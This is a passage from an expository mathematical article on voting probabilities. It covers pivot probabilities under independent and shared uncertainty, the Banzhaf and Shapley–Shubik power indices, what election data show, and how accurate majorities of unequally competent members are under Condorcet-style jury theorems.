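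The proof uses the Fourier formula, which writes P(S = j) as the average of G(z)z^(−j) around the unit circle, so P(S = j) cannot exceed the average absolute value of G(z) there. At angle t, the absolute value of member i's factor is the square root of 1 + 2p_i(1 − p_i)(cos t − 1), which is at most exp(p_i(1 − p_i)(cos t − 1)). Multiplying over the members gives the bound exp(σ²(cos t − 1)), which depends on the individual probabilities only through σ². The average of this bound around the circle equals the probability that two independent Poisson variables, each with mean σ²/2, take the same value. Multiplied by σ, that probability reaches its maximum of 0.4688 when σ² is about 0.79.

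The intermediate result gives a tighter upper bound for any particular σ. At σ = 3 the bound is 0.135, compared with 0.156 from 0.4688/σ. The 100 members with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 tie with probability 0.134, so no committee with the same standard deviation could make a tie much more likely.

The constant 0.4688 cannot be made smaller. Baillon and colleagues approach it with two large groups of equal size, one whose members are almost certain to vote yes and one whose members are almost certain to vote no. On average, about 0.4 people in each group vote the other way, and the vote ties with probability 0.53. If all members have the same probability of voting yes, the distribution is binomial and the constant falls to 0.4289. For large committees with substantial variance, both the binomial and the unequal case approach the normal curve's 0.3989.

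## Interchangeable members and an unknown common probability

Every calculation so far has taken the p_i as known, but often they aren't. A chair may know only that members vote yes about 70% of the time, and not who leans which way or how the committee will react to the next motion. If the members' probabilities vary independently, the vote total is binomial, but if all members share one unknown probability, the total is more spread out than the binomial, and pivot probabilities can be many times smaller or larger.

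### A separate draw for each member

Suppose each p_i comes from its own random draw, independent of the other draws, with mean m_i. For given p_i, the probability of a coalition is a product with one factor per member, p_i for a yes and 1 − p_i for a no. No p_i appears twice in a product, so P(S = k), which is a sum of such products, is linear in each p_i when the others stay fixed. The expected value of a product of independent factors is the product of their expected values. Averaging over the draws therefore puts m_i wherever p_i stood:

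P(S = k) = Σ over C with |C| = k of [ Π (i in C) m_i × Π (j not in C) (1 − m_j) ]

This is the Poisson-binomial distribution with probabilities m_1, …, m_n, and it is binomial if the means are equal. Only the means of the draws matter, so the total has the same distribution whether each p_i is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, set to 0 or 1 by its own fair coin flip, or fixed at 1/2.

For any particular set of draws, unequal probabilities still make the total less variable than a binomial with the same mean. The randomness of the draws adds back the missing variance, as it did when members of the running committee filled five seats at random. If every draw has mean m and variance v, the variance of the total given the draws averages n[m(1 − m) − v], and the randomness of the draws adds nv, which gives n·m(1 − m).

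The result applies to a single vote. If the draws happen once and the same five people then vote on a hundred motions, their totals follow the Poisson-binomial distribution with those five people's probabilities.

With uniform draws, every m_i is 1/2. In a committee of five under simple majority, a member is pivotal with probability C(4, 2)/2^4 = 0.375. With 101 members, the probability is C(100, 50)/2^100, or 0.080.

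### One draw for the whole committee

Now suppose that a single draw produces p, and every member votes yes with that same probability. The unknown p might reflect how good the motion is, as judged by people with similar standards. Given p, the votes are independent and the total is binomial. For someone who doesn't know p, the total follows a mixture of binomials, weighted by the density g(p) of the draw:

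P(S = k) = ∫ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k) g(p) dp, with p running from 0 to 1

If g is uniform, the integral of p^k (1 − p)^(n − k) is k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, and multiplying by C(n, k) leaves 1/(n + 1), so every total from 0 to n is equally likely. The total for the other n − 1 members is likewise uniform over its n possible values, so each member is pivotal with probability 1/n, whatever the quota. That is 0.2 for five members and 0.0099 for 101.

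The averaging argument for separate draws fails here because p appears several times in the same product, and the mean of p² is larger than the square of the mean. Two members both vote yes with probability E[p²], so their votes have covariance E[p²] − m², which is the variance v of p. If p is drawn uniformly from [0, 1], a member votes yes with probability 1/2, which rises to 2/3 if a particular colleague has voted yes. The correlation between their votes is 1/3, as Le Breton, Lepelley and Smaoui (2016) also calculate in *Correlation, Partitioning and the Probability of Casting a Decisive Vote*.

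A uniform draw is an extreme kind of ignorance, since it treats a motion that 5% of members would support as no less likely than one that 50% would. The beta family of densities allows milder versions. Its density is proportional to p^(a − 1) (1 − p)^(b − 1), its mean is a/(a + b), and the uniform is the case a = b = 1. The total then has the beta-binomial distribution,

P(S = k) = C(n, k) × B(k + a, n − k + b)/B(a, b)

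where B(x, y) is the integral of p^(x − 1) (1 − p)^(y − 1) from 0 to 1. Any two votes have correlation 1/(a + b + 1). With a = 7 and b = 3, the mean is 0.7, the standard deviation of p is 0.14 and the correlation is 0.09. The following table compares the three situations for five members with an average probability of 0.7 and a quota of three.

| | Running committee | Separate draws | Shared draw, a = 7, b = 3 |
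|---|---|---|---|
| 0 yes | 0.0012 | 0.0024 | 0.0105 |
| 1 yes | 0.0214 | 0.0284 | 0.0524 |
| 2 yes | 0.1274 | 0.1323 | 0.1399 |
| 3 yes | 0.3274 | 0.3087 | 0.2517 |
| 4 yes | 0.3714 | 0.3602 | 0.3147 |
| 5 yes | 0.1512 | 0.1681 | 0.2308 |
| Variance | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.43 |
| Chance of passing | 0.850 | 0.837 | 0.797 |
| Average pivot probability | 0.273 | 0.265 | 0.235 |

Even this mild shared uncertainty changes the chance of passing three times as much as replacing the running committee's distribution with a binomial does. The variance under a shared draw is n·m(1 − m) + n(n − 1)v, and the second term grows with the square of the committee's size.

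Members' probabilities can also differ in known ways while depending on the same unknown. One can then compute the Poisson-binomial distribution for each value of the unknown and average the results. Suppose the running committee's probabilities are all 0.1 higher on half of motions and 0.1 lower on the other half. The 0.9 member's pivot probability is 0.214 in the first case and 0.380 in the second, so it averages 0.297, compared with 0.320 without these shifts. The chance of passing averages 0.824.

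Because the unknown common probability makes the votes dependent, a member's pivot probability again differs from what Grimmett calls conditional influence. With five members, a common probability drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and simple majority, the motion passes with probability 0.8 when a given member votes yes and 0.2 when that member votes no. The conditional influence is therefore 0.6, three times the pivot probability of 0.2.

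### De Finetti's theorem and the shuffled committee

Votes that share a randomly drawn p are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probabilities stay the same when the members' names are shuffled. Bruno de Finetti proved conversely that if an infinite sequence of yes/no votes is exchangeable, its probabilities are the same as if p were drawn from some distribution and the votes were then independent, each yes with probability p. This p is the long-run fraction of yes votes. So anyone who regards an unlimited supply of members as interchangeable is committed to a mixture of binomials for the number of yes votes, even if they don't believe that a common p physically exists.

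The theorem needs the sequence to be infinite, or at least extendable without limit. Shuffling the names in a committee of known, unequal members gives exchangeable votes that fail this condition. The smallest example is a committee of two in which one member always votes yes, the other always votes no, and an observer doesn't know which is which. The two votes are exchangeable but always differ. To rule out both two yes votes and two no votes, a shared p would have to equal both 0 and 1.

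In general, shuffling gives every pair of votes the covariance

−Σ(p_i − p̄)²/(n(n − 1))

For the running committee the covariance is −0.10/20 = −0.005, and dividing by 0.7 × 0.3 gives a correlation of −1/42. If the person in the first seat voted yes, that person is slightly more likely to be the 0.9 member, so the 0.9 member is slightly less likely to be in the second seat. Under a shared draw of p, the covariance is the variance of p, which can't be negative. The shuffled votes also can't be the start of a long exchangeable sequence. The variance of a total of n votes can't be negative, so the correlation between exchangeable votes must be at least −1/(n − 1). A correlation of −1/42 is therefore impossible among more than 43 exchangeable votes.

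Filling the five seats without replacement gives the shuffled committee. Its total has the same distribution as before the shuffle, because S counts yes votes regardless of who casts them. When the pool is large, filling the seats with replacement gives nearly the same result. If five people are drawn at random from an assembly of 1,000 whose probabilities are as spread out as the example committee's, the covariance between any two votes is only −0.00002, and a binomial is almost exact.

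For any exchangeable votes, the pivot probability follows directly from the distribution of S. The counts of pivotal yes and no voters behind the two earlier checking identities don't require independence, and exchangeable members all have the same pivot probability. Adding the two counts and dividing by n therefore gives

P(S(−i) = q − 1) = [q·P(S = q) + (n − q + 1)·P(S = q − 1)]/n

For the shuffled running committee, this gives 0.6 × (0.3274 + 0.1274) = 0.273, the average of the five members' pivot probabilities. An observer who knows which member has probability 0.9 would use 0.320 for that member instead.

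### The 1/√n and 1/n rules

In a committee of five, the pivot probability is 0.375 with separate uniform draws and 0.2 with a shared one, and the ratio between the two grows with the size of the committee. With separate draws, the chance that 2k other members split evenly is (2k)!/(k! k! 4^k). By Stirling's formula, k! ≈ √(2πk)(k/e)^k, this is approximately 1/√(πk). For n = 2k + 1 members, the pivot probability is therefore about √(2/(πn)), or 0.798/√n. The likely vote totals span a range whose width grows like √n, so each has a probability of order 1/√n.

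When all members share one p drawn from the density g, the pivot probability is the integral of C(n − 1, q − 1) p^(q − 1) (1 − p)^(n − q) g(p) over p from 0 to 1. The factor multiplying g(p) integrates to 1/n and has a single peak at p = (q − 1)/(n − 1), whose width shrinks like 1/√n. In a large committee, a smooth g is nearly constant across this peak, so the pivot probability is approximately g(q/n)/n, or g(1/2)/n under simple majority.

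Good and Mayer (1975), who called the pivot probability the efficacy of a vote, and Chamberlain and Rothschild (1981) independently derived the 1/n rule without assuming that the common probability is uniformly distributed. In an electorate of a million, the pivot probability is about 1 in 1,250 if each voter flips a coin, and 1 in a million if all voters share a probability drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

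An unknown common probability can also raise the pivot probability. If 101 members each vote yes with a known probability of 0.7, a member is pivotal with probability 0.000013. If p is instead drawn from the beta distribution above, which has the same mean, the probability is 0.0101, nearly 800 times higher, because p is sometimes close to 1/2. *To vote or not to vote*, by Owen and Grofman, shows that for a known common p, the pivot probability falls slowly while p is near 1/2 and very fast as p moves further away.

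In large electorates, uncertainty about the common probability can change the chance of a tie enormously. If a million other people each vote yes with a known probability of 0.51, the chance of an exact tie is about 10^−90. If the 0.51 is a forecast with a standard error of 0.02, the chance is about 1 in 57,000. Gelman (2024), in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*, criticises people who believe figures like the first. He presents a lower bound by Toby Ord that needs no model of individual votes and assumes only that the distribution of the vote share has a single peak. On at least one side of 50%, the density then falls away from the centre, so its value at 50% is at least the average density on that side. Each side covers half the range of possible shares, so if the underdog wins with probability u, that average is at least 2u. In an electorate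 of n voters, a vote is therefore decisive with probability of at least about 2u/n. For an underdog with a 10% chance in an electorate of a million, this gives at least 1 in 5 million. The bound is useless for foregone conclusions, and Gelman notes that the chance of a tie in California in a presidential election is far below 1/n.

Separate and shared draws are easy to confuse. The average vote in a large electorate converges to the distribution from which p is drawn only if voters share the draw. In their 2002 paper, Gelman and colleagues conclude that it also does so when each voter has a separate p_i from a fixed distribution, which would do away with the 1/√n rule. But a million voters with separate uniform p_i would have an average vote within about 0.05 percentage points of 50% (one standard deviation), exactly like a million coin flippers.

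Real electorates fall between the two extremes, and Le Breton and colleagues analyse a family of models that connects them. They divide N voters into groups. Members of a group share a probability of voting yes, which is drawn uniformly and independently for each group. If all the groups are couples, the pivot probability is about 0.691/√N, against 0.798/√N for single voters. For groups of s voters, the same variance calculation gives √(6/(π(s + 2)))/√N, so groups of ten halve the single voters' figure. As long as the groups have a maximum size, as families and workplaces do, the probability still falls as 1/√N and correlation changes only the constant. If instead the number of groups is fixed and the groups grow with the population, as whole regions do, the probability falls as 1/N. With two equal groups it is about 2/N, because the average of two uniform draws has density 2 at one half.

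### Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik

Of the two best-known power indices, the Banzhaf measure corresponds to separate draws and the Shapley–Shubik index to a shared draw. A member's Banzhaf measure is the share of the 2^(n − 1) possible coalitions of the other members for which that member is decisive. Lionel Penrose proposed it in 1946, and John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965. For the Shapley–Shubik index, from 1954, the members join the yes side one at a time in random order, and a member's index is the probability that their joining makes the coalition a winning one. A given set of s other members comes before member i, and the rest come after, in s!(n − 1 − s)! of the n! orders.

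Straffin (1977), in *Homogeneity, independence, and power indices*, proved two theorems about pivot probabilities:

- If each p_i is an independent uniform draw, member i's pivot probability is the Banzhaf measure.
- If one uniform draw gives everyone the same p, it is the Shapley–Shubik index.

If each voter's probability is drawn separately from a uniform distribution, the votes behave as if every probability were fixed at 1/2, so each coalition of the other n − 1 voters has probability 1/2^(n − 1). The same holds for any independent draws with mean 1/2. If all voters share a single uniform draw p, a particular coalition of s others has probability ∫ p^s (1 − p)^(n − 1 − s) dp = s!(n − 1 − s)!/n!, which is its weight in the Shapley–Shubik index.

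For equal members under simple majority, the choice changes every member's figure by the same factor. Under other rules it can also change the members' relative power. In the UN Security Council, leaving abstentions aside, a resolution needs nine yes votes from the fifteen members and no veto from the five permanent members (Napel 2017, *Voting Power*). A permanent member is decisive if the other four permanent members and at least four of the ten elected members vote yes. An elected member is decisive if all five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine elected members vote yes.

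| | Permanent member | Elected member | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf measure | 0.0518 | 0.0051 | 10 |
| Shapley–Shubik index | 0.1963 | 0.0019 | 105 |

With coin flips, the other four permanent members all vote yes one time in sixteen. With a shared p they do so one time in five, which makes a permanent member more likely to be pivotal. An elected member is pivotal only when all five permanent members vote yes and six of the nine other elected members vote no, a split that a shared p makes unlikely.

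Straffin, quoted by Kaniovski, later advised using the Shapley–Shubik index for bodies whose members judge proposals by common standards and the Banzhaf measure for bodies whose members behave independently. For mixed cases he suggested dividing the members into groups, the model that Le Breton and colleagues later analysed. His example was amending Canada's constitution, where the four Atlantic provinces might share one draw of the probability while Québec and British Columbia each have their own.

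Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover, the main defenders of the equal-chance model, see the Banzhaf measure as the influence a voter has because of the rule alone, before anyone knows the members or the issues. They don't offer the model as a description of how people vote. *A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003) illustrates their view with a thought experiment. You will gain £1 million if a council passes a proposal and lose £1 million if it doesn't. You know the council's rule but nothing about its members, and one member offers to sell you their vote. The most you should pay, in millions of pounds, is that member's Banzhaf measure. In a council of five under simple majority, this is £375,000.

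The price depends, however, on how we model ignorance about the votes. Buying the vote changes the outcome only if the seller would have voted no and the other four split evenly, and each such change is worth £2 million. The probability that the purchase changes the outcome is 0.1875 if the votes are coin flips. If the members instead share a p drawn from a uniform distribution, it is 0.1, and the vote is worth £200,000. The principle of insufficient reason, which assigns equal probabilities when there is no reason to prefer any possibility, can apply to the 32 patterns of votes or to the six vote totals. Treating the patterns as equally likely gives the Banzhaf measure, while treating the totals as equally likely, and the patterns within each total as equally likely, gives the Shapley–Shubik index.

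Felsenthal and Machover object that Straffin's shared draw treats voters as "identical clones" with the same interests, which is already an assumption about their behaviour. They also separate two meanings of power, which Haimanko (2025) summarises in *On subgame consistency of the Shapley-Shubik power index* as influence over whether a proposal passes and the expected share of a fixed prize. Felsenthal and Machover think Banzhaf measures the first better, while Shapley–Shubik suits the second. The Shapley–Shubik index always adds up to 1 across the members, as shares of a prize should, whereas five equal members' Banzhaf measures add up to 1.875.

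Haimanko defends the Shapley–Shubik index as a measure of influence without assuming that members' indices sum to 1. If no member has a veto, a member's index equals the average of that member's indices in the games that result when each member in turn becomes inactive. For example, each of five members with a quota of three has an index of 1/5. If a colleague becomes inactive, the four remaining members still have a quota of three, and each has an index of 1/4. A member who becomes inactive has an index of 0. The average is therefore (4 × 1/4 + 0)/5 = 1/5. The Banzhaf measure lacks this property, since it is 0.375 in the five-member game but the corresponding average is 0.3. Haimanko proves that only the Shapley–Shubik index satisfies this property together with two standard axioms, even if the property is required in just one suitable game for each set of members. How much this supports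 the index depends on whether influence ought to average in this way.

The index also arises without a shared draw if members vote one after another in random order and the pivotal member is the one whose vote first settles the outcome, for or against. *Generalized roll-call model for the Shapley-Shubik index* (2016) shows that this model yields the index whenever votes are exchangeable, meaning that the probability of a pattern of votes depends only on the number of yes votes. Coin flips and the shuffled committee both meet this condition. According to *An Axiomatization of the Shapley-Shubik Index for Interval Decisions* (2019), no other vote distributions yield the index. In this model, however, who is pivotal depends on the order of voting, and exactly one member is pivotal each time.

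The ordinary pivot probability can also be a poor guide to influence when votes are exchangeable. In *Discussion topic*, an unsigned workshop note, five members vote under simple majority. Totals of two and three yes votes never occur, and the other twelve voting patterns are equally likely, so no member is ever pivotal. The note calls it absurd to conclude that the voters have no influence. It accepts the pivot probability as a measure of influence for an independent voter, whatever that voter's p_i, but not in general for dependent ones.

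### What election results show

If voters' draws are separate, so that they vote like independent coin flips, the standard deviation of the vote share falls like 1/√n, and large elections should nearly always be very close in percentage terms. Under a shared draw, the standard deviation hardly depends on n, and neither does closeness. The chance of a decisive vote is proportional to 1/n divided by this standard deviation, so it falls like 1/√n with separate draws and roughly like 1/n with a shared draw.

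In 1952, Penrose checked the prediction that, under coin-flip voting, the squared margin divided by the number of voters should average 1. Le Breton and colleagues recount that he found a far larger average in 26 American presidential elections and interpreted it as the typical size of blocs that voted together.

Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested it on a larger scale. They took the presidential vote in every US state from 1960 to 2000 and fitted a curve of the form c·n^α to the distance between the vote share and 50%. Coin flips predict α = −0.5 and a spread that doesn't depend on size predicts 0. The best fit was −0.16, with a standard error of 0.03. They repeated the exercise for five other sets of elections:

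- lower houses of US state legislatures, 1984–90
- US state senates, 1984–90
- the US House of Representatives, 1896–1992
- the US Senate, 1988–96
- European national elections, 1950–98

In each set the exponent was closer to 0 than to −0.5. The overall estimate is about −0.1, which makes the chance of a decisive vote proportional to roughly n^−0.9.

A simulation in the same paper supports the explanation that voters share swings of opinion. For each presidential election, the simulation shifted the votes in the 435 congressional districts to make the national result a tie, then grouped the districts at random into artificial states. This removes national, regional and state swings and leaves the districts' own variation. The fitted exponent became −0.494, almost exactly the coin-flip value of −0.5. California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont in 2000, so if it behaved like 38 independent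 Vermonts, its vote share would vary about one-sixth as much. In the real data, the uncertainty about the two states' results is similar.

The coin-flip model also predicts too many exact ties. The 2002 paper counts about 20,000 contested elections to the US House over a century, of which about 500 finished within 1,000 votes and none was a tie. That frequency of close results implies about 0.25 exact ties, whereas coin-flip voting with around 100,000 voters per election implies about 25. Mulligan and Hunter, in *The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote*, likewise find that one-vote margins become rarer as elections grow, except among the smallest US elections.

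These calculations still hold when recounts or court cases can decide a close election. Suppose a candidate's chance of being declared the winner rises gradually from 0 to 1 over a narrow range of vote shares around 50%. One more vote then raises that chance slightly anywhere in the range. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi show that these small increases add up to the same probability of changing the outcome as a single jump at exactly 50%.

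The choice between the rules matters when states or countries send representatives to a joint council. A citizen's influence is the chance of deciding the national vote times the chance that the country decides the council's vote, and the second factor is roughly proportional to the country's voting weight. The 1/√n rule therefore leads to Penrose's square-root law, which makes weights proportional to the square root of population, while the 1/n rule supports weights proportional to population. Penrose argued that a nation of 400 million should have ten times the votes of a nation of 4 million. Proportional weights would give it 100 times as many, and weights based on the 0.9 power of population would give it 63 times as many. Gelman and colleagues regard proportional weights as basically fair and hesitate to recommend the 0.9 power, mainly because it is less simple.

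Felsenthal and Machover's side can answer that a constitution should ignore how people happen to vote. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi quote Dennis Leech, who justifies counting every pattern of votes equally by each voter's right to choose freely. They respond that treating voters equally doesn't require treating all patterns of votes as equally likely, since a model with shared swings can also be symmetric among voters. This seems right, and it weakens the case for the square-root law, which depends on how often large elections are close. It doesn't refute the Banzhaf measure as a count of the opportunities a rule creates. But the election data clearly favour a shared unknown probability over coin flips for forecasting the chance that a vote will matter. The data come from electorates, so they don't show how strongly the members of a particular committee move together.

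## How accurate is a majority of unequal members?

In a jury of n members, where n is odd, member i's competence p_i is the probability that they vote correctly. If S is the number of correct votes, majority accuracy is P(S ≥ q), with q = (n + 1)/2. Condorcet's 1785 theorem assumes two options, one of them correct, and independent voters who all have the same competence p. As n grows, majority accuracy rises towards 1 if p is above 1/2, falls towards 0 if p is below 1/2, and stays at 1/2 if p is exactly 1/2.

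To see why accuracy rises, add two members to a committee of n. The newcomers change the outcome in only two situations. If the old committee had q − 1 correct votes, two correct newcomers turn a wrong decision into a right one. If it had exactly q, two wrong newcomers do the reverse. The net change in accuracy is

p² P(S = q − 1) − (1 − p)² P(S = q) = C(n, q) [p(1 − p)]^q (2p − 1)

which is positive when p is between 1/2 and 1. With p = 0.7, committees of one, three, five, seven and nine have accuracies of 0.7, 0.784, 0.837, 0.874 and 0.901. Progress is much slower near one half. With p = 0.51, a group of 1,001 is right with probability 0.737 and a group of 10,001 with probability 0.977.

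The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) distinguishes the claim that larger groups are more reliable from the claim that huge groups are infallible. When members differ in competence, the infallibility claim still holds under a mild condition, but larger groups are not always more reliable.

### Committees of a fixed size

Boland (1989) proved that a majority of unequal, independent members is more accurate than its average member if

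p̄ > 1/2 + 1/(2n)

Multiplying by n gives n·p̄ > (n + 1)/2, so the condition is that the expected number of correct votes exceeds a bare majority. In the proof, Hoeffding's theorem implies that a committee with this average is at least as accurate as the committee of equals, and Condorcet's theorem implies that the committee of equals is more accurate than one of its members.

Kanazawa stated the first of these steps as a separate theorem. If the average accuracy of n members is at least 1/2 + 1/(2n), a majority of unequal members is more accurate than a majority of equal members with the same average. For five members the threshold is 0.6. The committee in the running example averages 0.7, so its majority accuracy of 0.850 had to exceed the binomial's 0.837.

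Some way below the threshold, either kind of committee can win. For three members the threshold is 2/3, and committees that average 0.6 have quite different accuracies:

| Competences | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 0.810 |
| 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.650 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.648 |
| 1, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.640 |

When the average competence is close to one half, the majority's accuracy can be below one half even though the average is above it, or the reverse. In an example from Owen and colleagues, the competences are 1, 0.28 and 0.28, which average 0.52. The majority is wrong exactly when both weak members are wrong, so its accuracy is 1 − 0.72² = 0.4816. The complementary competences, 0, 0.72 and 0.72, average 0.48 and give an accuracy of 0.72² = 0.5184.

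*More, better or different?* (Arrhenius and Markström 2024) omits the size condition when it states that an unequal jury does at least as well as an equal one whenever the average is above one half. The committee 1, 0.28, 0.28 is a counterexample, since its accuracy is 0.482, while three members at 0.52 have an accuracy of 0.530. With an average of 0.52, Kanazawa's condition guarantees the statement for juries of 25 or more, although the statement also holds for some smaller juries.

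A different condition works for committees of any size. By Boland and Proschan's threshold, if every member is right at least half the time, spreading competences out around the same average cannot lower majority accuracy. Feld and Grofman (1984), in *The accuracy of group majority decisions in groups with added members*, use this to prove that such a committee is at least as accurate as its average member, and also show that it is at least as accurate as its median member. It can still be less accurate than its best member, as the committee in the running example is.

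Kanazawa's comparison does not show that diversity of opinion helps, although he reads his result as support for it. The comparison holds average competence fixed, so every weak member comes with a stronger one, and the stronger members make the group more accurate. Arrhenius and Markström illustrate this with three jurors whose competences are 1, 1 and 0.1, an average of 0.7. This jury never errs, because the first two jurors are always right and form a majority. Unequal competence is also a poor measure of diversity because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people with different backgrounds and information can be equally competent.

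Kanazawa's second theorem, on supermajorities, is false as stated. According to the theorem, if a correct decision needs a fraction r of the votes, the group is right more often than its average member when p̄ is at least r(n + 1)/n. For a two-thirds rule in a body of 100, that minimum is 0.673. But 100 equal members at 0.673 would cast 67.3 correct votes on average, with a standard deviation of 4.7, so they reach the required 67 only about 57% of the time. Most of the failures are deadlocks, since a two-thirds vote for the wrong option is extremely unlikely.

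The error is in Kanazawa's unproved claim that the equal group reaches the quota with probability at least p̄. This is Condorcet's theorem for simple majority, but it can fail for a higher quota, because a group whose expected number of correct votes only just meets the quota reaches it little more than half the time. In the body of 100, members need a competence of about 0.69 before the group is as likely to reach 67 correct votes as one member is to be right. Hoeffding's part of the argument still holds, so unequal members do at least as well as equal ones once their expected number of correct votes reaches the quota.

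### The best and worst ways to distribute competence

Hoeffding's result on extreme values simplifies the question of how much accuracy can vary when only the average competence p̄ is known. It is enough to consider committees in which some members are always right, some are always wrong and the rest share one competence. Owen and colleagues worked out which of these committees is most accurate under simple majority. Let α = n·p̄ be the total competence to distribute among the n members.

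- If α is at least q, give q members a competence of 1. The majority is then never wrong.
- If α is slightly less than q, divide it equally among q members and give the others 0. The majority is right when all q of them are, with probability (α/q)^q.
- If α is well below q, divide it equally among all n members.

As α rises through a narrow range, the best choice shifts from dividing evenly among all n members to dividing among a bare majority of q, with one fewer sharer at each step. With five members, all five should share when α is below 2.117, four when it is between 2.117 and 2.173, and three when it is higher. Owen and colleagues calculated these switching points for a few committee sizes and conjectured that the pattern holds generally.

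The same method gives the worst distribution when applied to the total incompetence, n(1 − p̄), because the majority is wrong exactly when at least q members are wrong. The example committee's total incompetence is 1.5, well below 3, so accuracy is lowest when all five members are equally competent. The accuracy of a five-member committee with average competence 0.7 therefore ranges from 0.837 to 1, and the example committee is near the bottom of that range.

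This recipe also gives the average competence above which the majority must be right more than half the time. That threshold is 0.529 for three members, 0.524 for five, 0.514 for eleven and 0.502 for 101. An eleven-member committee with an average of 0.51 has an accuracy of only 0.474 if five members are always right and the other six each have a competence of about 0.10.

When the average is exactly one half, the uncertainty does not disappear as the committee grows. The best distribution gives each of q members a competence of n/(n + 1), and their majority is right with probability

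[n/(n + 1)]^((n + 1)/2)

This is 0.5625 for three members and 0.579 for five, and it approaches e^(−1/2), or about 0.61, as the group grows. The limit is the Poisson probability of no errors, because the q members together make half an error on average and the majority is correct only if they make none. The worst case is the mirror image, and its accuracy approaches 0.39. So Owen and colleagues conclude that a large group with an average of one half can have any accuracy between 0.39 and 0.61.

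In such committees, nearly half the members are always wrong, the rest are almost always right, and the variance of S is only about one half however many members there are. If the variance instead grows with the size of the committee, the normal approximation gives an accuracy close to one half. If the competences are symmetric around one half, as with 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the accuracy is exactly one half.

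### Very large committees

Owen and colleagues proved that if average competence stays at a fixed level above one half, majority accuracy tends to 1 as the committee grows, however competence is distributed among the members. Once the committee is large enough, equal competence gives the lowest majority accuracy for that average, and by Condorcet's theorem even this accuracy tends to 1.

The theorem does not specify how quickly accuracy improves as the group grows. Feld and Grofman take three members with competences 0, 0.76 and 0.76, whose average competence is 0.507 and whose majority has an accuracy of 0.578, and combine the group with copies of itself. If a coin toss breaks ties, the accuracy is 0.544 for six members, 0.558 for nine and 0.557 for thirty. By the normal approximation, it reaches 0.9 only at about 4,500 members.

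Berend and Paroush (1998), in *When is Condorcet's Jury Theorem valid?*, found the exact condition for an infinite sequence of independent voters whose first n members form the committee. Write μ for the mean of S and σ for its standard deviation. Majority accuracy tends to 1 if and only if

(μ − n/2)/σ → ∞

or, from some size onwards, more than half the members are certain to be right. The second possibility covers only artificial cases. As long as some fixed share of the members stay away from both 0 and 1, the condition reduces to (p̄ − 1/2)√n → ∞. The average may therefore sink towards one half, provided that it does so more slowly than 1/√n.

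One direction of the proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits the probability that a random quantity is far from its mean. The majority is wrong only if S falls at least μ − n/2 below its mean, which has probability at most σ²/(μ − n/2)². This bound tends to zero if the ratio in the condition tends to infinity.

For the other direction, suppose the ratio is below some constant c for infinitely many committee sizes. If σ grows without limit, the total is approximately normal, and at those sizes the accuracy is at most about Φ(c), which is less than 1. If σ stays bounded, almost all members are nearly certain to be right or nearly certain to be wrong. In this case, Berend and Paroush pick out a fixed set of members who could err. With positive probability these members all err together, and the others then cast too few correct votes to make a majority reliable.

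One example has p_i = 1/2 + i^(−h) for all but the first few members, so each member is slightly more accurate than a coin flip but less accurate than the one before. The excess μ − n/2 grows like n^(1−h)/(1 − h), while σ is about √n/2. For h below 1/2, the ratio of the excess to σ grows without limit and the majority's accuracy tends to 1. At h = 1/2, the ratio tends to 4 and accuracy tends to Φ(4), or about 0.99997. For h above 1/2, accuracy tends to one half, even though every member is more accurate than a coin flip.

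When h = 1/2, the limit depends on the size of the advantage. For example, if p_i = 1/2 + 0.1/√i, the first member has a competence of 0.6 and the hundredth 0.51, and the majority's accuracy approaches only Φ(0.4) ≈ 0.655 as the committee grows.

The average competence of a panel's members is also not enough to determine how often they agree. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) examines when a correct majority is more likely than a split vote, which is the same as unanimity being more likely than a wrong majority. For a large panel of equals, the dividing line is a competence of 4/5. Below it, the chances of unanimity and of a wrong majority both shrink as the panel grows, but the chance of unanimity shrinks faster. A panel with half its members at 0.999 and half at 0.55 averages only 0.77, yet a correct majority is more likely than a split at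 every size checked in the paper, up to 400. Each additional member multiplies the chance of unanimity by about 0.74 on average and the chance of a wrong majority by about 0.69. For equal members at the same average, the factors are 0.77 for unanimity and 0.84 for a wrong majority.

### When a new member helps

The argument that proved Condorcet's theorem also works for unequal members. If two people with competences a and b join an odd committee whose old majority was q, Feld and Grofman's formula gives the change in accuracy:

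a·b × P(S = q − 1) − (1 − a)(1 − b) × P(S = q)

So the newcomers help if and only if the product of their odds exceeds a ratio that belongs to the old committee:

ab/[(1 − a)(1 − b)] > P(S = q)/P(S = q − 1)

Suppose a committee starts with one member, whose accuracy is 0.9. The ratio of its probability of being right by one vote to its probability of being wrong by one vote is 0.9/0.1 = 9. Adding two members raises the committee's accuracy if the product of their odds of being right exceeds this ratio. Members with accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7 have odds of 4 and 2.333, with a product of 9.333, so adding them raises the accuracy slightly, from 0.9 to 0.902. For these three members the ratio is 0.398/0.092 = 4.33. The remaining two members, with accuracies of 0.6 and 0.5, have odds of 1.5 and 1, with a product of 1.5, so adding them lowers the accuracy by 0.052, to 0.850.

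If all the old members have competence p, the ratio is p/(1 − p) at every committee size. Two newcomers of equal competence then improve the majority's accuracy if their odds exceed the square root of the old members' odds. For a committee at 0.7, newcomers above about 0.604 help, even if they lower the average competence. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen theorems in search of the truth*, list this effect as "Stupidity Can Sometimes Be Offset by Numbers", and add that the newcomers must still average more than one half. The formula implies the same requirement for any committee in which q correct votes are at least as likely as q − 1, because the ratio is then at least 1, and the product of two people's odds exceeds 1 exactly when their competences add up to more than 1.

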